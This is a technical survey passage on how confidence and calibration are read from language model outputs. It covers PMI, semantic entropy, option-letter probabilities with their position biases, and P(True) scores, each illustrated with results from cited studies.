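PMI measures how much the question raises an answer's probability, not how probable the answer is. If the question raises one answer from 0.001 to 0.02 and another from 0.3 to 0.6, the ratios are 20 and 2. PMI ranks the first answer higher, although the second is thirty times as probable given the question. In the algebra above, P(c | d) remains in the denominator even when the wording's share cancels exactly, so PMI still measures the relative increase. Philosophers of science use the same ratio as one measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis,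 which they distinguish from the hypothesis's probability given the evidence.

Wiegreffe and colleagues identify another drawback of PMI. By Bayes' theorem, ranking options by PMI is the same as ranking them by how probable they make the question. Questions, rather than wordings, then compete for probability, so an answer that suits many questions, such as "water" in a science quiz, gets a low score for each.

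In their experiments, PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the options. It generally lowered accuracy with the two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and OpenAI's text-davinci-003. PMI can still be a good rule for picking an option, particularly with a base model, but it is not a degree of belief, because it is a ratio that can reach 1,000.

### Adding up the wordings

The other remedy is to add the probabilities of all wordings of an answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, define the probability of an answer class c as

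P(c | x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every wording y in c

An answer-class probability is the chance that a model gives a particular answer in any wording. If a model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the answer-class probability of Paris is 0.9. Like a credence, this probability belongs to a proposition rather than a string, but that alone does not make it a credence.

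A program cannot go through every possible reply, so Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers, group those with the same meaning and add up the probabilities in each group. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other, given the question. The researchers use a smaller language model to check this. On 300 answers that they labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time for trivia questions and 95.5% for questions about a conversation. They then use the group probabilities to compute semantic entropy, which is an entropy over meanings instead of strings. In the Paris example, grouping lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33.

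Grouping answers by meaning helps to predict errors. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested this on 30 combinations of model and question set, with one-sentence answers. Semantic entropy, which is computed over the groups, had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over separate strings and 0.698 for P(True). These figures measure how well the scores distinguish between questions, since every answer to a question has the same entropy.

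The main version also normalizes each answer's probability for length before adding, then rescales the sums to total 1, so the results no longer equal the frequencies with which the model gives each answer. A simpler version, which uses a class's share of the sampled answers as its probability, does estimate those frequencies and performed about as well.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether the class probability is calibrated. They sampled 50 answers per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, and used the probability of the most likely class as the confidence score. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence, but many instruction-tuned models were not.

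Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation. Suppose a model's top class has a probability of 70% on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every wording in that class would improve the model's predictions of text. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated for a given way of grouping answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. Training a base model consists of making such improvements, so few easy ones should remain. The result holds separately for each grouping, and a model can be calibrated for one and badly calibrated for another.

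### Estimating a class from a few samples

*Semantic Uncertainty* and its successors often use about ten samples per question, which gives only a rough estimate of a probability. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, the more frequent one in a sample of ten has an average share of 0.62, so using the largest observed share overstates confidence. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) therefore treats the exact probability of the top class as an ideal that no finite sample attains.

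Small samples also miss whole classes. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compare this to ecologists' problem of estimating how many species they have not yet seen. One standard estimate of the total number of classes is kn / (n − f), where k is the number of classes seen in n samples and f is the number of classes seen only once. If ten answers fall into four classes and two of those occur once, the estimate is 4 × 10 / 8 = 5, so one class is probably missing. McCabe and colleagues found that semantic entropy from small samples was too low on average, and that a correction based on this kind of estimate made it more accurate.

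In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) instead track the missing probability. They fine-tuned five variants of a model and ran a program that searched for likely answers, recording how much probability each variant gave to answers the search never wrote out. A class's lower bound is the smallest total probability that any variant gives to its known wordings. Its upper bound is the largest total after each variant's unexplored probability is added.

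With a single model, the earlier example (probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, with 0.10 unexplored) would give the intervals 0.55–0.65 and 0.35–0.45. The system answers only if one class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound and at least as large as the unexplored probability. On trivia questions without a source text and on questions about a passage, it answered between a quarter and half of them, and more than 90% of its answers were correct.

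### Which answers belong together

More samples do not help if it is unclear which answers belong in the same class. Suppose a model, asked where a poet was born, answers "Paris" with probability 0.6, "a city in France" with 0.3 and "Berlin" with 0.1. "Paris" implies "a city in France" but not the reverse, so the two-way test puts them in separate classes. Their probabilities would be incoherent as degrees of belief, because the broader claim must be at least as probable as the narrower one.

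One could instead score each claim by adding up the probabilities of all the replies that imply it. "A city in France" would then get 0.9 and "Paris" 0.6. But the vaguer reply is compatible with Paris, so the support for "Paris" could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. The bath example has the same flaw, because "Bathtub" is not strictly another wording of a whirlpool bath, which is one kind of bath.

Researchers have handled such cases in opposite ways. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, some samples gave the year 1998 and others 1 October 1998. Their method put these in two classes and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely fabrication. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, instructs its grouping model to merge answers that differ only in detail, and even answers that recommend the same class of drug. It argues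 that semantic entropy does not need a uniquely correct grouping. This may be true when semantic entropy is used only as a warning signal, but in the example of the poet's birthplace, the leading class has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9 depending on the grouping.

A looser test can also make the result depend on the order of the samples. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as equivalent if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, "a city in France" matches both "Paris" and "Lyon", which do not match each other. Their program compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group. If "a city in France" comes first, all three answers form one group. If "Paris" comes first and "Lyon" last, "Lyon" gets its own group.

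An answer can also give more information by adding a second claim. *Granuscore* (2026) distinguishes a finer-grained answer, such as "Paris" rather than "a city in France", from a longer one that gives more information about things at the same level. Suppose the replies to "Who directed Fight Club?" are "David Fincher, in 1999" with a probability of 0.5, "David Fincher, in 1998" with 0.3 and "David Fincher" with 0.2. The two-way test puts them in three classes, the largest with a probability of 0.5, although every reply names Fincher. Scoring the claims separately gives Fincher a probability of 1. The date is harder to score because 1999 has a probability of 0.5 among all replies but 0.625 among those that give a date, and summing the probabilities does not determine how to count replies without a date.

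Farquhar and colleagues handle longer texts by splitting them into single claims. They extracted 150 claims from 21 biographies by GPT-4, had a model write six questions that each claim might answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This method detected false claims better than asking the model whether they were true. But the score depends on the generated questions, which they name as the main source of error.

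Summing the probabilities of different wordings measures how often a model gives an answer, but ignores any confidence expressed within that answer. Suppose a model, asked how a weighted coin will land, always replies "probably heads". The score for heads is 1 if that reply is counted as "heads" and 0 if it is not, although "probably" suggests a value in between. Similarly, a model that always replied "unknown" would have a semantic entropy of zero, the value for complete certainty. In the biography test, Farquhar and colleagues therefore set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers contained such a phrase.

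Even with perfect grouping, the sum can mislead when a question has several correct answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What is an over-the-counter drug I can take for a headache?" Of 20 sampled answers, 6 are acetaminophen, 12 are ibuprofen and 2 are wrong. Although 90% of the answers are correct, the two correct classes have shares of only 0.3 and 0.6. Someone could be almost certain that each drug is suitable, but the two class probabilities cannot both be close to 1 because the probabilities of all classes sum to 1.

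Wang and colleagues measured the effect on 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while the average agreement among its sampled answers fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. P(True), which scores one proposed answer at a time, fell only from 79.2% to 75.4%. To correct for the effect, they added the sequence probabilities of the sampled responses even when the answers differed, which improved calibration on a mixture of these questions. This total applies to the whole question, so acetaminophen, ibuprofen and any wrong drug in the sample all get the same score.

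## The probability of an option letter in multiple-choice questions

If a prompt lists the possible answers and asks for a letter, nobody has to group different wordings of the same answer. In the format that Kadavath and colleagues used, a question about the capital of Australia looks like this:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Choices:
 (A) Canberra
 (B) Sydney
 (C) Melbourne
Answer:
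```

If Canberra is option A, its option-letter probability is the probability that the label "A" comes next. Researchers usually divide this by the total for all the option letters, so that the options' scores add up to 1. If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.45, 0.27 and 0.09 over the full vocabulary, their scores are 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11.

Each letter is a single token, so the score needs no correction for length. Surface-form competition also disappears, because the prompt fixes the wording of each option. An option's length and wording can still influence which letter gets the highest probability, since the whole list is in the model's input, but the score is calculated only from the letter's probability.

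### Calibration with lettered options

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on several collections of multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA and on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were difficult for the models. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It was worse when the options had no letters and the model had to write out its choice in full.

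Newer base models are also well calibrated in this format. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.005 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.007 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Instruction-tuned models often do worse. Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.017 as a base model and 0.204 after instruction tuning. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected a similar problem by rescaling the logits.

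These figures depend on whether the scored token includes a leading space. Many tokenizers have one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space before it. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the natural next token includes the space, but some researchers put the space in the prompt and score the bare letter. For the Gemma base model, scoring the bare letter raised the ECE from 0.017 to 0.074 and lowered accuracy from 58.0% to 56.3%. The choice also determined whether Llama 3.1 70B Instruct or Qwen 2.5 72B ranked first among the 15 models that *Mind the Gap* compared.

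### The list as a condition

A letter probability is best read as the probability that an option is right given that one of the listed options is right. Suppose a model's credences for the capital of Australia are 0.5 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney, 0.1 for Melbourne and 0.1 for all other cities together. If the prompt lists only Sydney and Melbourne, Sydney's score should be

P(Sydney | Sydney or Melbourne) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75

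The model has received no new evidence for Sydney. Its credence in Sydney is still 0.3, and its credence that both options are wrong is 0.6, but the scores for the two options have to add up to 1.

Ordinary calibration tests cannot detect this problem because their questions nearly always include the right answer among the options. A model can be perfectly calibrated on these questions and still give Sydney a probability of 0.75 as the capital of Australia when Canberra is not an option.

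In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) measured what happens when the condition fails in three decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. The models chose software tools for a request, passages that support an answer, and articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state had violated. When every correct option was removed, the top option still had an average probability between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and task.

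If a list of options covers every possibility, the answer is certain to be on the list, so conditioning on that makes no difference. An option's score should then equal the probability of "yes" when the same model is asked whether that option is right. Li, He and Li (2026) tested this in *Beyond Calibration* with 160 items for which exactly one of three labels had to apply. Jev's two probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 on average, so missing possibilities cannot be the only reason why an option scores differently in a list than on its own.

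### "None of the above"

Adding the option "none of the above" is one way to cover every possibility. With the credences in the example, the options Sydney, Melbourne and "none of the above" should receive scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6.

Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above". They wanted to know whether a model can judge each option independently, since the usual format only requires it to compare the options. Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help. The change made some questions ambiguous, but the researchers thought it made sense for the vast majority.

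Later models had the same weakness. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions for which "none of the above" makes sense as an option, and let the models reason in writing before answering. When the phrase replaced the right answer, accuracy typically fell by 30–50%. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. The drop was smaller in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer and then find that it is missing. When the phrase replaced a wrong option, accuracy hardly changed. The probability GPT-4o mini gave its chosen letter was only about 0.03 lower on average when the right answer was missing, so it was of little use for detecting the problem.

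The decision models of 2026 often use the "none of the above" option correctly. When Munot filled the rest of the list with options taken at random from other questions, the models chose it in 93–100% of cases. When the other options were wrong passages from the same question, they chose it in 79–88%. On the human rights cases, where the wrong options were plausible legal ones, they chose it in only 7–37%.

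### Do the odds survive a change of list?

If letter probabilities are conditional credences, the ratio between two options should not depend on what else is on the list. If Sydney is three times as probable as Melbourne when Canberra is listed, it should still be three times as probable when Canberra is removed. Choice theorists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. We could then compute the scores for a shorter list by dropping the missing options and rescaling the rest.

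*Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example of how models violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that removing one option should not change the odds between the others. Asked how important family is, a model might assign 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". If "not at all important", which had very little probability, were removed, the figures might become 75% and 15%. The odds between the two answers would fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

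Li and Chen (2026), in *JevCascade*, tried to predict a model's accuracy on one list of 15 options from its scores on another. The predictions were off by 1.6 to 15.8 percentage points for two generative models, Qwen3 4B and 8B, compared with about 0.5 for a group of decision models. Li and Chen attribute the gap to the fact that the decision models in this test score each label separately, whereas a generative model has the whole list in its prompt, so changing the list changes the context in which it scores every option.

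Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured how adding a third label changed the odds between the right label for a text and its strongest wrong rival. They listed the labels in the prompt for their generative model, the base Qwen3.5 4B, and scored each label's full name rather than a letter. One added label typically changed Qwen's odds by a factor of two to three. For Jev, the factor was between 1.2 and 1.7. The choice between the first two labels was close for these texts, and Qwen was right on only 55% of them, so a stronger model's odds might change less.

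A list of options can provide information about a question, so coherent credences allow some change in the odds. For example, a student who sees only Sydney and Melbourne on an exam paper might reasonably reconsider both. But Rajput and colleagues found that even an unrelated news topic shifted the odds between two banking requests, and that topic seems unlikely to provide any relevant information.

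Rescaling can still work as an approximation. When Munot removed the highest-scoring correct option from lists with several correct options, the average score of the next correct option came within 0.01 to 0.13 of the value that rescaling predicts. A letter probability would thus be a conditional probability in a coherent model, but the scores of real models fit this reading only roughly.

### Preferences for letters and positions

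To answer with a letter, a model has to find the right option and then match it to its label. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the second ability symbol binding. GPT-3 often lacked it. Given the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, it preferred "A", for pizza. When pizza and French beans were swapped, it still preferred "A", which now stood for French beans.

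To measure symbol binding, Robinson and colleagues put the options in every possible order and computed the share of orders in which the model chose the option it chose most often overall. Four options have 24 orders. A model that always replies "A" chooses each option in 6 of them, so it scores 25%, and a model unaffected by order scores 100%. GPT-2 scored close to 25%. OpenAI had made Codex by training GPT-3 further on code, and InstructGPT by training it further to follow instructions. Codex and the largest InstructGPT scored about twice as high as GPT-3.

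Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found similar preferences in 20 models. Llama 30B answered 53.1% of MMLU questions correctly with the options in their original order, 68.2% when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. The cause could be the letter or the place in the list, so they tested each separately. They measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the positions of the right answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the bias was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters, so that "D" might label the first option, reduced it only to 5.1, but removing the letters reduced it to 1.0. This model's bias therefore came mainly from the letters. Llama 30B still clearly preferred certain positions without the letters.

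Zheng and colleagues propose a correction called PriDe. It treats the observed probability as a product of two factors:

P(letter) ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option's content

Suppose a model's belief is 0.75 for Sydney and 0.25 for Melbourne, and its preference is 0.3 for "A" and 0.7 for "B". If Sydney is option A, the products of belief and preference are 0.225 for Sydney and 0.175 for Melbourne, so Sydney's score is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.175) = 0.56. If Sydney is option B, the products are 0.525 and 0.075, and its score is 0.88. Averaging the two scores gives 0.72, but the geometric mean of the two odds, 9 to 7 and 7 to 1, is 3 to 1, which matches the model's belief of 0.75. PriDe saves computation by estimating the letter preference from a small sample of reordered questions and then removing it from the scores on the remaining questions.

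Zheng and colleagues describe the second factor as the model's "true belief" about the content, but their method, PriDe, cannot establish that. It assumes that the belief is the same whatever order the options appear in and that the letter preference does not depend on the content. Even if both assumptions hold, the corrected score is conditional on the options listed.

Preferences of this kind persist. When Munot gave the decision models five identical copies of a correct option, each copy should have had a probability of 0.2, but the gap between the most and least probable copies averaged 17 to 79 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose the first copy 98% of the time on two of the three tasks. On lists with one correct tool, its accuracy fell from 80% when that tool was first to 67% when it was tenth. The accuracy of Jev and d1 changed by no more than four points, so a position preference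 may matter little when one option is clearly better.

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, found that the bias persisted after training on multiple-choice questions. They attributed it mainly to weak symbol binding, which is the model's ability to link each letter to the content of its option. They reduced the bias by training the model on the content of the options as well as on the letters.

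### Scoring the letter or the text

When a model has poor symbol binding, its letter probabilities may not reflect its knowledge of the answer. Robinson and colleagues compared letter probabilities with three scores for the text of each option. The table gives the accuracy of each method on OpenBookQA, in percent.

| Model | Sequence probability | Length-normalized | Divided by probability without the question | Option letter |
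|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 35.0 | 46.8 | 57.4 | 41.4 |
| InstructGPT | 41.8 | 49.6 | 58.4 | 77.4 |
| Codex | 43.0 | 51.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |

For GPT-3, dividing an answer's probability by its probability without the question scored 16 points higher than using the probability of the option letter. For the two models with better symbol binding, the letter's probability scored highest, by 17 to 19 points. Codex also did better with letters on 16 of 20 question sets, and its average gain from using them was 9.7 points across all 20.

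These comparisons changed both what was scored (the letter or the option's text) and whether the prompt listed the options. Zheng and colleagues kept the list, removed the letters and scored each option by its length-normalized likelihood. Accuracy usually fell, which suggests that the letters help, but some of the loss may have come from the length normalization, which can favour long options.

### When the first token and the written answer differ

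A letter probability describes the first token of a reply, but instruction-tuned models often begin with a word such as "Sure" instead of a letter, or refuse to answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the letter with the highest first-token probability matches the answer the model goes on to write.

The researchers tested six instruction-tuned models on questions from MMLU and 414 survey questions on public issues. The instructions ranged from a simple request to select one option to a demand to start with a single letter. For the survey questions, the researchers shuffled the options ten times. They let each model write its full reply, then used a trained classifier to identify the option the model had chosen. The classifier for the survey replies agreed with human labels 99% of the time.

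On the survey questions, the mismatch rate for the Llama 2 models ranged from 66.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused some of the mismatches, but a considerable share remained when refusals were excluded. The table shows the results for MMLU, where the models were instructed to answer with only a single letter.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
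|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The two methods can have similar accuracy but choose different answers. For Mistral 7B v0.2, accuracy differs by less than half a point between them, yet they choose different answers to one question in ten. On those questions, the highest letter probability measures confidence in an answer that the model does not give.

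The prompt could also affect the first token more than the written answer. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's most probable letter was C on about 85% of the survey questions, compared with 32% under the instruction to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, compared the stability of written and first-token answers. Gemma 7B had a mismatch rate of 56.8%, and its accuracy was 50.8% for written answers and 30.2% for first-token answers. For Gemma and the Llama 2 models, the written answers changed less when the researchers introduced typing errors or reordered the options. Where the mismatch rate was above 50%, written answers also had less position bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe. Mistral 7B had a mismatch rate of 10.2%,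 and its written and first-token answers were about equally stable. For models that tend to start with a space or the word "Answer:", the researchers also tried reading a later token. This helped slightly, but the written answers were still more stable.

Rescaling the option letters' probabilities to sum to 1 can hide the fact that the model was unlikely to start its reply with a letter. If A and B have probabilities of 0.0012 and 0.0008 and almost everything else goes to "Sure", their rescaled scores are 0.6 and 0.4, the same as if those had been the original probabilities. Checking the letters' total probability before rescaling would reveal this case, but it would not catch a reply such as "A possible answer could be C", in which the first token, "A", is an article and not an option letter. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions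 in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* and call the error misinterpretation.

They tested somewhat newer models and found that the problem now varied between models. To fix it, they begin the model's reply with a phrase such as "my answer is:" and then read the letter probabilities. On MMLU, this raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 33.9% to 72.1%, so the usual method had missed more than half of what the model could answer. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 63.1% to 68.4% and Phi-4 14B from 76.4% to 79.7%, while Qwen 2 7B gained only 0.2 points. Adding an instruction to the prompt instead raised Gemma 2 to 70.2%, but it lowered Mistral-Nemo 12B from 65.1% to 58.1%. The opening phrase also improved calibration. However, the phrase is part of the scoring context, so the score applies to a reply that the model might not have begun that way by itself.

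## P(True), the model's judgement of a proposed answer

Sequence probability and option-letter probability both depend on which answer the model is likely to give. Kadavath and colleagues proposed putting a finished answer in the prompt and measuring how the model classifies it. Applied to the earlier example, their prompt looks like this:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Sydney
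Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the reply that means "true", which here is "(A)". The wording varies between studies. Gekhman and colleagues label the two choices "CORRECT" and "INCORRECT". Phalod has the model reply with the word itself and adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "True", such as "TRUE" or "True" with a space before it.

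Let p_T and p_F be the probabilities of the two replies over the full vocabulary, and z_T and z_F their logits. Some researchers use p_T as it stands. Others divide it by the total for both replies:

P(True) = p_T / (p_T + p_F) = 1 / (1 + exp(z_F − z_T))

The division cancels the softmax total, so the score depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 2 in favour of "true" gives a score of 0.88, whatever the probability of other replies.

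The two versions can rank answers differently. Suppose one answer has a p_T of 0.30 and a p_F of 0.10, and another has 0.40 for both. The second answer scores higher without division, 0.40 against 0.30, but the first scores higher with it, 0.75 against 0.50. The versions nearly agree when almost all the probability falls on the two replies. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *RankAlign* that most of the probability falls on these replies when the prompt is a yes/no question.

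If the replies are letters, a preference for one letter can distort the score. Suppose a model's preference for "A" over "B" multiplies the odds of "true" by 1.5. A score that should be 0.50 becomes 0.60, and one that should be 0.90 becomes 0.93. If the preference is the same for every answer, it shifts the scores without changing their order.

### Writing an answer and classifying one

P(True) measures how the model classifies a proposed answer, whereas sequence probability measures how likely the model is to write it. "NYC" and "New York City" split the probability of being written, but both can have a P(True) close to 1, so a rare wording does not automatically lower an answer's score.

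P(True) doesn't need a correction for length either, because it doesn't multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Unlike dividing by length, P(True) can in principle lower the score of "David Fincher, in 1999" when the model is unsure of the date, without changing the score of "The film was directed by David Fincher".

But the sequence probabilities of all possible replies sum to 1, so raising one lowers others, and P(True) lacks this useful constraint. Each P(True) comes from a separate prompt with its own softmax, which constrains only the probabilities of "true" and "false" for the same answer. A model can therefore give Canberra 0.8 and Sydney 0.6 as the capital of Australia, just as Gemma gave both BMW and Volvo more than 0.9. This helps when a question has several correct answers, as with the headache drugs, but when the answers exclude each other, the scores can be incoherent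 as credences.

### Calibration with and without examples

Kadavath and colleagues first tried the true/false format on answers written by people. They took the correct option and one random wrong option from each multiple-choice question, and asked models about each separately. Their largest base model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

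The models then judged their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, missing-word puzzles, school mathematics and programming problems. With a fixed prompt containing six general examples, the 52-billion-parameter model's scores clearly separated correct from wrong answers but were poorly calibrated, and typical scores were close to 0.5. Twenty examples from the same task made the scores reasonably well calibrated. The extra examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so the scores already contained most of the ranking information and the examples mainly corrected their scale.

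Models judged their own answers less well than the human-written options. One likely reason is that a model samples wrong answers in proportion to their probability, so the errors it has to judge are mostly ones to which it already assigns high probability. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at classifying answers from smaller models than from larger ones, although this may also be because smaller models make cruder mistakes.

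Showing the model other answers it had sampled clearly improved the scores on all the short-answer tasks, and helped less with long solutions and programs. The prompt listed five "brainstormed" answers to the question and then asked whether a particular one was true. Combining 20 examples with five samples gave the best Brier scores.

Listing sampled answers in the prompt also changes what P(True) measures. If "Thomas Jefferson" appears four times among five samples, the prompt contains a rough estimate of that answer's class probability, which the model can use. P(True) computed this way therefore partly measures how often the model gives the answer, so its agreement with sampling-based scores is weaker evidence that two independent measures coincide.

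### Ranking the candidates for one question

Gekhman and colleagues made the most direct comparison between P(True) and the two likelihood scores. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about who made a product, wrote a book, married a person or released a musician's records. They chose these kinds of question partly because the answers are hard to guess.

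As in the Volvo example, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where it was missing. A larger model from another family, Qwen 2.5 14B, labelled each candidate correct or wrong. The researchers checked 1,080 of these labels by hand and estimated the model's accuracy at more than 99%.

They then computed a score called K for each question and each readout:

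K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

K is like an AUROC within one question, except that a tie counts as a failure. On the Volvo question, P(True) therefore has a K of 0.625 (5/8) but an AUROC of 0.69. Averaging K over questions gives every question equal weight, and a measure gains no advantage by separating easy questions from hard ones.

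P(True) had a higher average K than sequence probability and length-normalized likelihood in all 12 combinations of model and relation. This is strong evidence that, for short factual answers and models of this size, P(True) ranks rival answers better. The result doesn't show that the scores are calibrated, because K depends only on order.

The researchers also trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the model's hidden states, the numbers that the network computes between its input and its output. They trained it on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature. The probe beat P(True) in all 12 combinations. Its average K was 40% higher in relative terms, 57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On the Volvo question, it ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

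A probe predicts correctness from hidden states rather than output probabilities, and it learns from labels of which answers are correct, so it is not a readout in the sense used here. Its success shows that the hidden states contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. In early experiments the probe did about equally well whether the hidden states came from a prompt to answer the question or from a prompt to check an answer. The information was therefore available in both contexts, even though their output probabilities rank answers differently.

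### Correct answers that the model never writes

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it.

An answer with a probability of 0.003 has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An answer that never appears therefore almost certainly has a probability well below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues also checked this directly. In 7.2% of all questions, no correct answer appeared in any wording, the reference answer had a sequence probability below 0.01, and the probe ordered every pair correctly.

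A probe that had only learned to recognize probable answers could not produce this result. The probe's correct training examples were greedy answers, which tend to be probable, and its wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which produces less probable text. A probe that had learned only this difference would have given a very low rank to an answer that the model never writes.

Such answers limit how much a better confidence score can help when a program samples many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest sequence probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%. When the reference answer was always among the candidates, choosing with the probe gave 32.0%.

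### The gap between generating and validating

The generator-validator gap is a mismatch between the answers a model writes and the answers it accepts. In 2023, Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues proposed a measure that tests whether a model accurately judges its own top answers. The measure does not cover less probable answers, such as "Volvo Buses", that a model would accept but rarely write.

Rodriguez and colleagues therefore compare the two scores across many candidates. For the generator they take the log-odds of the answer's first token, and for the validator the log-odds of "yes" against "no":

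generator score = log [p / (1 − p)]

validator score = log [P(yes) / P(no)]

They then compute the correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The table gives the correlations for the base model Gemma 2 2B on two tasks: naming the category a thing belongs to, and judging whether one word can replace another in a sentence.

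| Task | All pairs | Correct pairs only | Wrong pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 0.764 | 0.548 | 0.451 |
| Word substitution | 0.584 | 0.328 | 0.365 |

The correlation over all pairs is higher because both scores tend to be high for correct answers and low for wrong ones. Within each group, that shared tendency no longer raises the correlation, and the two scores rank the correct answers much less similarly.

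Some disagreements of this kind are not inconsistencies. Gemma preferred "yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but "mammal" was an unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of" and ranked 554th among the examples by generator score. A person who is sure that a poodle is a mammal would also be more likely to say "dog". Both tasks allow several correct answers, and the generator must divide its probability among them, so even a model with perfectly coherent beliefs could have a correlation well below 1.

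Another of their examples is harder to explain away. "Fruit" was the most probable continuation of "Olives are a kind of", yet the model answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. This kind of conflict between the answer a model would write and its judgement of that answer makes it hard to say what the model believes.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tried to remove the gap by training the model on pairs of answers to make "yes" more probable for whichever answer had the higher generator score. On the category task, the correlation rose from 0.764 to 0.942, but the validator's AUROC for telling correct from wrong answers fell from 0.970 to 0.935. On word substitution, the correlation rose from 0.584 to 0.766 and the AUROC hardly changed, but the generator almost stopped ranking correct words near the top.

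Agreement between two scores does not guarantee that either has improved. Training them to agree also does not show which of the original scores, if either, measured the model's belief.

### Leniency toward the model's own answers

Chat models receive text divided into turns, each marked as written by the user or the model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether P(True) depends on whose turn contains the answer. They used exam questions from MMLU and six instruction-tuned models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They placed each of the four answer options in the model's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model whether that option was correct.

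The same answer scored 0.158 higher on average when it appeared as the model's own. The increase ranged from 0.070 for Qwen3 30B to 0.312 for Gemma 3 4B. Calibration also got worse, with the ECE rising by 0.098 on average. The selection effect in the earlier study cannot explain this, because the researchers inserted every option, right or wrong, instead of letting the models choose.

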